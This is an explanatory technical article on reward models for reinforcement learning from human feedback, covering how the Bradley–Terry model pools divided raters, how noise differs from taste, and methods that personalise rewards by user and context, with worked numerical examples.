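# Reward models that account for the user, the context, time and the noise in human feedback

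## What a standard reward model leaves out

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response or behaviour. Developers use the score to train an AI system or to choose among its outputs, mostly when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. Most people can still say which of two attempts they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses large numbers of these judgements to shape a system's behaviour.

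A rater is anyone who supplies feedback for training, and the user is the person whose preferences the reward should represent. When a household robot learns from its owner, the rater and the user are the same person. A chat assistant usually learns from a pool of raters, whose preferences are taken to represent everyone else's.

The standard reward model treats the pooled judgements as if one consistent person had made them all. It has no input for who was judging or when, and it models all human error with a single fixed curve. An expressive reward model also accounts for the user, the time, the context (facts about the task, the situation or the conversation that change which behaviour is better), and how noisy or biased each kind of feedback is.

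### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF ultimately trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats a language model's prompt as the situation and its response as the action.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described an early version for deep learning. A person compared segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from a reward fitted to those comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, whose sequence of training steps became standard.

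Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations that people wrote. Raters then compare responses to the same prompt. To build the reward model, the developers replace the final layer of a fine-tuned language model, which normally produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They train this network so that its scores agree with the raters' choices as closely as possible. The last stage is reinforcement learning, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy, which is the language model being trained, generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model it started from, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

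The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the predominant approach. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

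A gap of 0 gives a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a rater compared two answers to the question of who is president of South Africa, and preferred the one naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, its loss on this comparison is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the Zuma answer 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

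The formula has no variable for the rater or the time, and no parameter for the amount of noise. It therefore assumes that everyone shares one reward and that preferences never change, so a choice from last year counts exactly as much as one from this morning. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry assumes identical annotators and homogeneous noise, so for a given reward gap between two responses, a careful expert and an inattentive beginner make mistakes equally often. In the notation of later sections, the formula fixes every rater's rationality parameter, β, at 1. The prompt is an input, so the model accounts for some context, but it scores responses identically for two people who type the same prompt for different reasons.

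### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one. For 60% of them the short answer is better by a reward gap of +2. For the other 40% the gap is −2. Each rater follows Bradley–Terry perfectly, so the first group picks the short answer 88.1% of the time and the second group 11.9% of the time. The pooled choice rate is the average over raters, which is also how Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define it:

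$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.119 \approx 0.576$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training brings the model's choice probabilities as close as it can to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a single pair the match is exact, so an observed probability of 0.576 gives a fitted reward gap of log(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31.

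The pooled model's gap of 0.31 matches no rater in the group. A person with that gap would barely care about length, but every rater cares quite a lot. The average of the raters' gaps is also different, at 0.4. The pooled model predicts "short" every time and is right on 57.6% of new comparisons, while a model with the right gap for each rater would be right on 88.1%. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.31 more precise.

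A small gap in reward can still produce a policy that strongly favors one answer. Under the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the odds become about 21 to 1, and the policy gives everyone the short answer roughly 96% of the time, including the 40% who wanted the long one.

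The fitted gap can also have the opposite sign from the average gap. If the minority's gap doubles to −4 and nothing else changes, the average gap becomes −0.4, in favour of the long answer, but the pooled rate is still 0.536 and the fitted gap still favours the short one, at +0.14. Raters who already choose the long answer almost every time can hardly choose it more often, even if their preference for it grows stronger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who was sampled, the assumed choice rule and the loss, rather than a neutral "human preference".

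A larger reward model can still have this problem. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from responses that the network's internal features don't distinguish and one from preferences that no single score can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second. In their example, the pooled raters prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by two to one. Fitting these preferences would require a score gap of log 2 for each pair, or 3 log 2 in total, but the gaps around a cycle always sum to zero. If the network can't distinguish two of the responses, there is no cycle to fit. On synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

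Length is a realistic example. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets that normally supply only aggregated ones. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of the divergent pairs and found that verbosity was a cause of disagreement in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two answers to whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace were 356 and 53 words long. The researchers also trained Bradley–Terry reward models, which scored the two responses about as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if training used every rater's label and not only the majority's.

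### Two functions in place of one

The general form replaces the single score with two separate pieces:

$$r(\text{behaviour};\ \text{user},\ \text{context},\ \text{time})$$

$$p(\text{feedback};\ r,\ \text{rater},\ \text{feedback type})$$

The reward, r, is what this person wants in this situation at this moment. The feedback model, p, is the assumed rule linking what a person wants to the feedback they give, including errors and biases. The feedback type is the form the feedback takes, such as a comparison, a rating, a demonstration, a correction or a click. The standard reward model is the special case in which r does not depend on the user, the time or any context beyond the prompt, and p is the plain logistic curve for every rater. The standard method therefore already contains a feedback model, though a very rigid one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)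 likewise describes Bradley–Terry as a probabilistic model of the human labeller.

The reward and the feedback model must stay separate because the policy maximises only the reward. If the reward includes a rater's mistakes, the policy learns to reproduce them. If the feedback model treats a minority's real wishes as noise, training filters them out. Both cases can produce the same observed disagreement.

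Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous forced choices. The pooled rate on a question reveals the average lean and nothing about its source, so no test on such data can reliably tell a noisy group from a split one, or either from a group that had no preference and picked because the form required it. What does help is asking the same rater twice. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals exactly half the lasting variation between raters. Offering a "no preference" option exposes the hidden ties. Applied to the example above, their formulas give:

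| What lies behind the 57.6% | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% with a gap of +2, 40% with −2 | 48.8% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Everyone has a gap of 0.31 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Everyone is usually indifferent, otherwise picks short | 48.8% | 48.8% | 84.8% |

The group in the first row needs personalisation, the second needs averaging over more data, and for the third the system should perhaps ask what the person wants. We can't distinguish these groups using anonymous data, because it supplies only the first column, which is the same in every row. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows a related limit. Without information about who gave each label, no estimator of the usual loss-minimising kind can consistently recover how much reward gaps vary across users.

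Raters differ in lasting ways and also make errors, but the proportions are still in dispute. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to individual taste and trace more than 75% of it to task ambiguity, verbosity or complexity. However, they assigned these causes by reading examples from existing data, in which several different people had judged each pair. Taste is a plausible explanation, but the data don't show whether the same raters would choose the same way again.

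In studies of repeat judgements, raters are not very consistent. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where one person had rated nearly the same prompt more than once. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to more than half of such pairs. One rater scored an identical exchange, "Hello" answered by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what preference a personalised reward model could learn from these scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check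 whether raters have stable preferences before personalising to them.

Even repeated questions can't always distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake. A common extension of Bradley–Terry multiplies the shared reward gap by a reliability number for each rater. If everyone in the example has a gap of +2, and reliability is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, this model fits every choice, including repeats, exactly as well as a model of two groups with opposite tastes. In the two-group model, 40% of people like long answers. In the reliability model, those same people like short answers but consistently report the reverse. The second account is implausible for answer length, but less so for a rater who misreads the instructions, or who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks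 cannot catch that kind of error. Separating what people want from their mistakes therefore requires either an assumption about how people err or evidence other than their choices.

### Where the programme comes from

Two papers present the case for richer models, one starting from the feedback model and the other from the reward model. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticize the assumption that people are noisy but unbiased. The Boltzmann distribution is the standard rule for noisy choice among any number of options, and with two options it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lindner and El-Assady call for human models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. A personal model would account for personality and prior knowledge. For example, a novice may be unable to demonstrate a task well but still judge other people's attempts competently. On context,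 they suggest that a doctor may evaluate an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does. They also object that most models stay static through an interaction, while people learn, tire and lose motivation. The paper is a position statement with eighteen research questions and no experiments. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that the simple models persist because they keep learning tractable.

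Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning agents in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They called for "expressive reward models" that take information about the user and the session as input, where a session is one continuous period of interaction between a person and a system. Such models might also represent change over time, and would need to learn how irrational or uncertain each type of feedback is. The paper offers a conceptual framework and a prototype interface, but does not show that such a reward model predicts people better.

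A reward model can treat the human as a separate agent with a partly hidden state, which lets it represent things like fatigue or growing knowledge. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may need large amounts of data before its rewards are useful. A simpler model has fewer free parameters and is easier to train, but it cannot represent fatigue. The pooled model in the example had one gap to estimate. With 1,000 users, ten kinds of task and twelve months, and no assumptions connecting them, the same pair of answers has 120,000 gaps, and almost all of them would have no data.

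Developers need less feedback from each person if they can make assumptions about what people share. If a developer knows that raters fall into the two groups of the example, a single answer from a new rater identifies the right group 88% of the time. Metz and colleagues consider a separate reward model for each person infeasible in most settings. They propose to share what people have in common through meta-learning (training across many users so that the model can adapt to a new one from few examples), with layers for the population, the user and the session. How much feedback this saves depends on how similar people are, both in what they want and in the errors they make.

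## Giving the reward model information about the user

The most direct way to personalise a reward model is to give each person an ID and learn a separate reward for each ID. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, point out two problems with this. Preference datasets often contain no user identifiers, partly for privacy reasons, and a model that relies on IDs has nothing to go on when a new user arrives. Most methods therefore compute a representation of the user, z, from something the person has supplied, such as a few past choices. The reward model takes z as an extra input:

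$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big)$$

This is still the Bradley–Terry model, except that the reward now depends on the user. The feedback model is unchanged, so any lasting difference between two people's feedback is modeled as a difference in their rewards, even if it arises because one of them misreads the instructions.

A reward model can represent the user as a hidden vector, a list of weights, a position among a few typical users, or a paragraph of text. This choice affects how much information a new user has to supply and whether they can check what the system has inferred about them.

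### A hidden vector

Suppose a new user comes from the divided group in the earlier example, where 60% prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The user picks the short answer in two of three comparisons. Each short choice multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the majority by 7.4 (0.881/0.119), and each long choice divides them by 7.4. The odds start at 1.5 and end at about 11, so there is a 92% probability that the user belongs to the majority.

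This calculation is easy because we know the groups in advance. With real users we don't, and an exact calculation would have to sum over every possible value of z. Variational preference learning (VPL), which comes from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, uses a neural network to approximate the answer. This network, the encoder, takes a set D of one person's past choices and outputs a probability distribution q(z | D) over hidden vectors. The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

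$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where A is the response that the same person preferred in a further comparison. The first term rewards the pair of networks for predicting that choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a fixed prior distribution p(z), and it penalises the encoder for placing users far from the prior. Without it, the encoder could give every training user a remote point of their own, and the rewards in between, where new users are likely to fall, would be meaningless.

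For language models, a pretrained model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder combines the embeddings of the user's past choices into z, and a small network scores a new response from z and the response's embedding. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied widely with z, which makes it hard to train one policy for many users. They therefore replaced a response's raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1.

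Poddar and colleagues tested VPL only on simulated users. In a maze task, users preferred different goals. A policy trained on the pooled reward headed for a wrong goal, while VPL's policy could reach either. The language experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each user was assigned one attribute and preferred the response that scored higher on it. The experiments kept only the pairs on which these users disagreed, so a pooled model could hardly beat chance. The models were compared on pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which a model scores the preferred response higher. With two types of user and the Llama 2 7B model, VPL reached 76.4%, against 47.2% for Bradley–Terry. With four types and the much smaller GPT-2, it reached 61.5%, against 53.5%.

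Later tests of VPL have been less favourable. When Nam and colleagues ran it on their own version of the two-type task, with a reward model of half a billion parameters, it scored 58.4%, compared with 58.1% for Bradley–Terry. They suspect that compressing everything about a user into one fixed-length vector loses too much information. VPL may also have done better in the original experiments because they drew each user's past choices from a fixed pool of only 16 or 100 questions, which lets an encoder learn what each answer indicates. Nam and colleagues also trained VPL on simulated users who preferred to talk about either cats or dogs. Its accuracy was 100% for these users but fell to 44.8%, slightly worse than guessing, for users who preferred rabbits or birds.

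VPL also makes limited use of extra data from a new user. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRe* that the hidden vectors and the accuracy barely changed as new users supplied more examples. The encoder's weights are fixed by then, so if it represents an unfamiliar kind of user wrongly, more examples of the same kind don't correct the error. Poddar and colleagues note that VPL also assumes past choices represent the user without noise. This is a strong assumption for a method that may have only two choices to work from, because raters are inconsistent when they judge the same thing twice.

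### Weighted sums of shared features

A second approach assumes that people judge responses by the same criteria but care about them to different degrees. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of person h for response y to prompt x as

$$r_h(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y),\,w_h\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,y)\,w_{h,i}$$

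The function φ gives each response d scores, called reward features, which are the same for everyone. The vector w holds one person's weight for each feature. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and a rater chooses between a short, cool answer with scores (1, 0) and a long, warm one with scores (0, 1). Someone with weights (2, 0.5) has a reward gap of 1.5 in favour of the short answer and picks it 82% of the time. Someone with weights (−2, 0.5) has a gap of −2.5 and picks the short answer 8% of the time.

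Training learns the features φ and all the raters' weights together from ordinary comparisons, so nobody has to name the features. Each comparison needs a label showing which rater made it, but the label can be anonymous. For a new user, the system freezes φ and fits only the d weights to that user's own comparisons. This is logistic regression, where any local optimum is also a global one, so a short calculation reliably finds the best weights.

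If the model has too few features, it can't represent how raters differ, and if it has too many, it can become a separate reward model for each rater and learn nothing that applies to anyone else. Even with the right number, the features can only describe differences that appeared among the training raters.

This raises the question of how many raters a developer needs, and Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that speaks to it. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. For any fixed model that takes the user into account, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

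$$\big|L_{\text{true}}-L_{\text{train}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\;\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The left side is the distance between the model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population of users. V_within is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person.

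Only V_within is divided by n. More comparisons from the same raters therefore give a better picture of those raters, but they don't make the raters more representative of everyone else, and the bound levels off above zero however large n becomes. More raters shrink the whole expression, eventually in proportion to 1/√m. For illustration, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound on the error |
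|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.148 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

Collecting 100 times as many comparisons from the same 20 raters barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters cuts it by more than 90%.

For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when as many raters as possible each give one comparison. But this doesn't mean that collecting comparisons this way is a good method for personalising a reward model.

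If each rater makes only one comparison, rater labels carry no information, so the data can't distinguish raters who disagree from raters who answer noisily. The bound limits how far the training loss can be from the true loss, but it doesn't show that the true loss is low. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to the model that training selects, which loosens it by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the model's complexity. They also show that if all users agree, adding the user as an input can't lower the best achievable loss and generally loosens the bound.

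Their main experiment used simulated users, who each liked or disliked each of 13 simple features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. The reward model, built on Google's Gemma 1.1 2B, learned its own features from about 61,000 UltraFeedback examples. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of their choices correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

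The most informative baseline was a pooled reward model whose final layer the researchers refitted to each new user. It did no better than the pooled model without refitting, which suggests that pooled training doesn't preserve the features on which people disagree. However, the simulated users suited the method well, because their preferences were weighted sums of features and they never made mistakes.

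A second experiment used existing reward models as simulated users. Each had learned from real people's judgements, so it represented the average of some group. The researchers kept only examples on which these models disagreed substantially, and gave the system 50 comparisons from a reward model it had not trained on. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, has essentially the same architecture, and the two groups developed it concurrently. Bose and colleagues borrow the idea from recommender systems. They picture a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each possible response, nearly all of it empty, and assume that every row is a weighted sum of a few basic rows. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so opposite tastes need separate basic rewards, such as one that favours short answers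 and one that favours long ones. No user can have a stronger preference than the most extreme basic reward allows.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on both simulated and real people:

| Data | Users | Comparisons per new user | Bradley–Terry, new users | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 2,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit post summaries | 40 real raters | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
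| PRISM | 1,286 real participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Half of the users in each row supplied training data and the other half were new. The Reddit figures are for 150 comparisons from each training rater. With 100 comparisons per rater, Bradley–Terry fell to 60.0% and LoRe only to 66.2%.

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, given that it had only about four comparisons per person and that many people in the dataset rate near-identical exchanges quite differently. It also did exactly as well on new users as on those it had trained on. In this experiment, both LoRe and the Bradley–Terry baseline were linear functions of the same frozen embeddings. If every user had the same weights, LoRe could represent only what the baseline could, so the user weights are the natural explanation for the gain. Accuracy for new users also rose steadily as they supplied more examples.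 Still, no other method in this section shows a gain this large for new users in PRISM.

### Mixtures of prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), a pluralistic alignment framework, builds on an older idea from psychology called the ideal point. Each person has an ideal response in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Someone whose ideal answer is 150 words long would choose a 53-word answer over a 356-word one, but would choose a 140-word answer over both. A single weight on length can't represent this preference, because it makes either the shortest or the longest answer the best.

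PAL assumes that each person's ideal point, a, is a blend of K prototypes that everyone shares:

$$a_h=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{h,k}\,p_k,\qquad w_{h,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{h,k}=1$$

A learned function f maps responses and ideal points into a space where distance should correspond to how people judge similarity. The probability of choosing A over B depends on how much farther B is from the ideal point:

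$$\|f(B)-f(a_h)\|^2-\|f(A)-f(a_h)\|^2$$

If we expand the squares, the term that involves only the ideal point cancels, leaving

$$\|f(B)\|^2-\|f(A)\|^2+2\,\langle f(A)-f(B),\,f(a_h)\rangle$$

The last part is a weighted sum of shared features, with f(a) as the user's weights, and the rest is the same for everyone. PAL is therefore closer to the reward-feature models than it looks. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special case of their formula.

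PAL's main restriction is that a user must fall between the prototypes. If f leaves length unchanged and the prototypes' ideal lengths are 50 and 350 words, PAL can represent a person who wants 200 words but not one who wants 500. More prototypes would cover more people, but each adds a weight that the system has to estimate for every new user. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that new users then needed to supply more comparisons, and that modelling diverse preferences with too little data per person could make predictions worse than those of a single shared model.

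PAL's best result comes from partly artificial data. Chen and colleagues took real people's choices between AI-generated images and added colour filters to create two groups with different tastes. When the groups' tastes differed most, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, against 75.4% for a model with one shared preference. On real raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, adding prototypes made essentially no difference: PAL's accuracy was 59.28% with one, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten.

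Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data. The raters followed a strict rubric, and the project kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. This would certainly remove some differences in taste. It can't have removed all of them, since LoRe gained a few points on summary comparisons from the same source, and PAL also beat Bradley–Terry on such comparisons in Bose and colleagues' tests when each training rater supplied 100 of them. With 150, PAL was slightly behind for new raters.

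### A description in words

The last approach describes the user in ordinary language and puts the description in the reward model's prompt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a persona, a short description of the user. Nam and colleagues' method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), uses a summary and trains the language model that writes it.

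The training is needed because an ordinary language model often summarises the wrong thing. In the cats-and-dogs task, one untrained summary described a user as preferring "short, factual information", which was no help in predicting whether the user would choose a response about cats. Nobody can write down the correct summary in advance, so PLUS judges a summary by its usefulness:

1. The summariser reads a few of the user's past choices and writes a summary z of at most 50 or 100 words, depending on the task.
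2. The reward model reads z and scores two new responses, A and B, of which the user preferred A.
3. The summariser receives log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) as its own reward, and reinforcement learning makes summaries that led to good predictions more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

*RLPF*, an earlier method for recommender systems, also trained summaries by how well they supported predictions, but it kept the predictor fixed.

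 After training, the summary for one user in the cats-and-dogs task described an interest in "cat behavior and properties", excluding dogs.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves accuracy over Bradley–Terry by a relative 11–77% with simulated users. The lower figure matches the UltraFeedback task with four types of user, where accuracy rose 6.2 percentage points, from 56.25% to 62.45%. The upper figure is harder to reconstruct, because the largest gain, on the cats-and-dogs task, was from 44.15% to 99.80%. That is a relative gain of 126%, the figure given in an earlier version of the paper. This gain mostly reflects the design of the task. Half the users liked cats and half liked dogs, so a pooled model could only guess, and any method that inferred the favourite animal from past choices, as VPL also did, would be roughly twice as accurate as the pooled model.

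The rabbits-and-birds test is better evidence that summaries help. PLUS scored 93.7% on these unfamiliar preferences, while a reward model that read the past choices instead of a summary scored 72.5%.

The gains on real people are much smaller. Nam and colleagues trained on about 1,000 PRISM participants and tested on held-out conversations. PLUS correctly predicted 62.9% of choices and Bradley–Terry 59.8%. The test set had about 1,000 comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. On 308 new users, Bradley–Terry did better, predicting 62.9% of choices to PLUS's 59.7%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to PRISM being small relative to the variety of its participants, and suggest that Bradley–Terry, which pools all users, does well by predicting the majority's choice.

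Summaries can also be given to a language model that was not part of the training. When GPT-4o predicted which response a new PRISM user preferred, a PLUS summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% both with and without the summary. Even without information about the new users, it predicted their choices more accurately than any of the small personalised reward models that had such information.

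Nam and colleagues also had GPT-4o write responses using the summaries. A reward model scored these above GPT-4o's default responses 72% of the time, but no users judged them. The reward model was given what each user had said they valued in a survey, and it predicted only about 62% of real choices. Some of the personalised responses also repeated the user's stated values, for example by mentioning "the importance you place on safety", and it is unclear whether real users would rate this as highly as the reward model did.

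### Data, cost and legibility

| Method | What the system stores about a user | What a new user supplied in the experiments | Work needed to add a user | Can the user read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | A hidden vector | 2–8 comparisons | One pass through the encoder | No |
| Reward features | One weight per feature, for example 32 | 10–50 comparisons | A logistic regression | Only if someone can name the features |
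| LoRe | One weight per basic reward | About 4–50 comparisons | A small optimisation | Only if someone can name the basic rewards |
| PAL | One weight per prototype | From none to 1,000 answers | A small optimisation | Only if someone can name the prototypes |
| PLUS | A summary of up to 100 words | 2–4 past choices | Writing one summary | Yes |

The third column lists the small amounts of data the researchers tried, which in several cases weren't enough. VPL and PLUS both did worse than a pooled model on new PRISM users. PAL can also start with no data on a new user by treating them as the average of previous users, but this provides no personalisation.

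PLUS can use more kinds of data than VPL, LoRe, PAL and reward features because it can summarise any text. The other methods learn about a user from comparisons, which people rarely make in normal use because a chatbot usually gives one answer. When Nam and colleagues removed the rejected responses from the comparisons, accuracy on the two-type UltraFeedback task fell only from 69.4% to 68.3%. This test doesn't fully reproduce ordinary chat, since a user's chosen response still reveals a preference that a lone answer may not.

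These methods need very different amounts of compute. Chen and colleagues ran PAL on a single consumer graphics card, typically in under two hours. It had 594,000 trainable parameters in the Reddit experiment. LoRe can be as simple as one linear layer on top of an existing reward model. PLUS trains two language models at once, one of them by reinforcement learning, on two to four data-centre processors. Its reward model must also process a summary every time it scores a response.

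In addition to the reward model, the system needs a way to produce responses that suit each user. Weighted sums make this easier, because developers can train one policy for each feature or basic reward, then use existing methods to blend the policies according to a user's weights without further training. A text summary can go directly into the assistant's prompt, as in the GPT-4o experiment, and the assistant may then not need a personalised reward model.

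### What a profile reveals

Every method in this section stores information about each person, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that any of them may end up using private data to tell users apart. They recommend removing sensitive information before training, but this is difficult when that information also predicts the person's choices. For example, PRISM deliberately includes conversations about values and controversial subjects, such as abortion and religion. A model that predicts which answer on abortion someone will prefer has in effect inferred something about their views.

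Storing a profile as a vector, or list of numbers, hides it mainly from the user, who can't read it as they could a paragraph. Anyone with the reward model and the stored vector can predict which of any two responses the user would choose, even on subjects the user never discussed. In Poddar and colleagues' experiments, the vectors formed visible clusters that matched the types of user.

A text summary can reveal what a user has asked about more plainly than a few dozen weights would. Nam and colleagues instructed the summariser to ignore the topics of particular conversations, but one summary of a PRISM participant still mentioned comparisons of charities and advice about architecture.

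Text has the advantage that the user can read it too. *RLPF* (2024) argues that summaries in general give people more control than embeddings do, because people can inspect and edit them. Nam and colleagues also propose showing users their summaries, and suggest that developers consider letting users edit or delete parts of them. A user could then remove the line about charities, or correct a summary that treats a hurried choice as a lasting preference. The user would not be able to see such a mistake in a hidden vector.

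Reading a summary is only useful to the user if its words affect the reward model's predictions as their ordinary meaning suggests. PLUS doesn't guarantee this, since it rewards summaries for producing accurate predictions, whether or not they describe the user correctly. Some are hard to interpret, such as one with the claim that conciseness is valued "when detailed explanations are already provided". But the summaries also helped GPT-4o, which wasn't trained with the summariser and so could only have relied on the words' ordinary meaning. A more direct test would be to let users edit their summaries and check whether the reward model's predictions then move closer to their choices.

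A simpler way to get a profile that the user understands is to ask for one. PRISM participants rated how much they cared about eight attributes of a response, such as factuality and creativity, on a scale from 0 to 100. A reward model that received only these ratings predicted 62.6% of choices for known users and 62.3% for new ones. PLUS predicted 62.9% and 59.7%. On this evidence, a short questionnaire works about as well as a learned summary for known users and perhaps better for new ones. The user can also correct the ratings by moving a slider.

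## Giving the reward model the task and the session

A slider that records how much someone values creativity has one setting for everything they ask. But the same person may want a lot of creativity in a short story and very little in a contract summary. Even with a perfect user profile, a reward model would get some comparisons wrong if it had no information about the task.

A user's personal background, such as medical training or the country they live in, carries over from task to task. Task context is what the user needs the response for. The immediate conversational context is what the user and the assistant have already written, such as a request for vegan recipes two messages ago.

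*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft covers vitamin C and the invention of the topping in the 1960s, and the other covers sales and supply chains. Even with the same student, prompt and drafts, the first draft is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the second is better if it is for a business studies competition.

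A rater who sees only the prompt has to guess its purpose, and raters who guess differently may disagree even if they have the same tastes. Pitis and colleagues suggest that many comparisons, perhaps most, depend on missing context, and note that agreement between raters can be as low as about 65%.

Context only affects a comparison if it changes the two responses' rewards by different amounts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use conciseness as an example. We can write their idea as

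$$r=-k\,(z-\gamma_{\text{task}})^2$$

where z is how concise the response is, γ is the ideal conciseness for the task, and k is how much it matters to miss the ideal. Suppose k is 10 and the ideal is 0.8 for a summary and 0.4 for a story. A response with a conciseness of 0.8 then beats one of 0.4 by a reward gap of 1.6 if the task is a summary, so a rater picks it 83% of the time. If the task is a story, it loses by the same gap.

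### Choosing a context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues split a vague comparison into two steps: identify the context, then judge the responses within it. Let Δ be the true reward gap between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model picks ĉ, then

$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|\;\le\;\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

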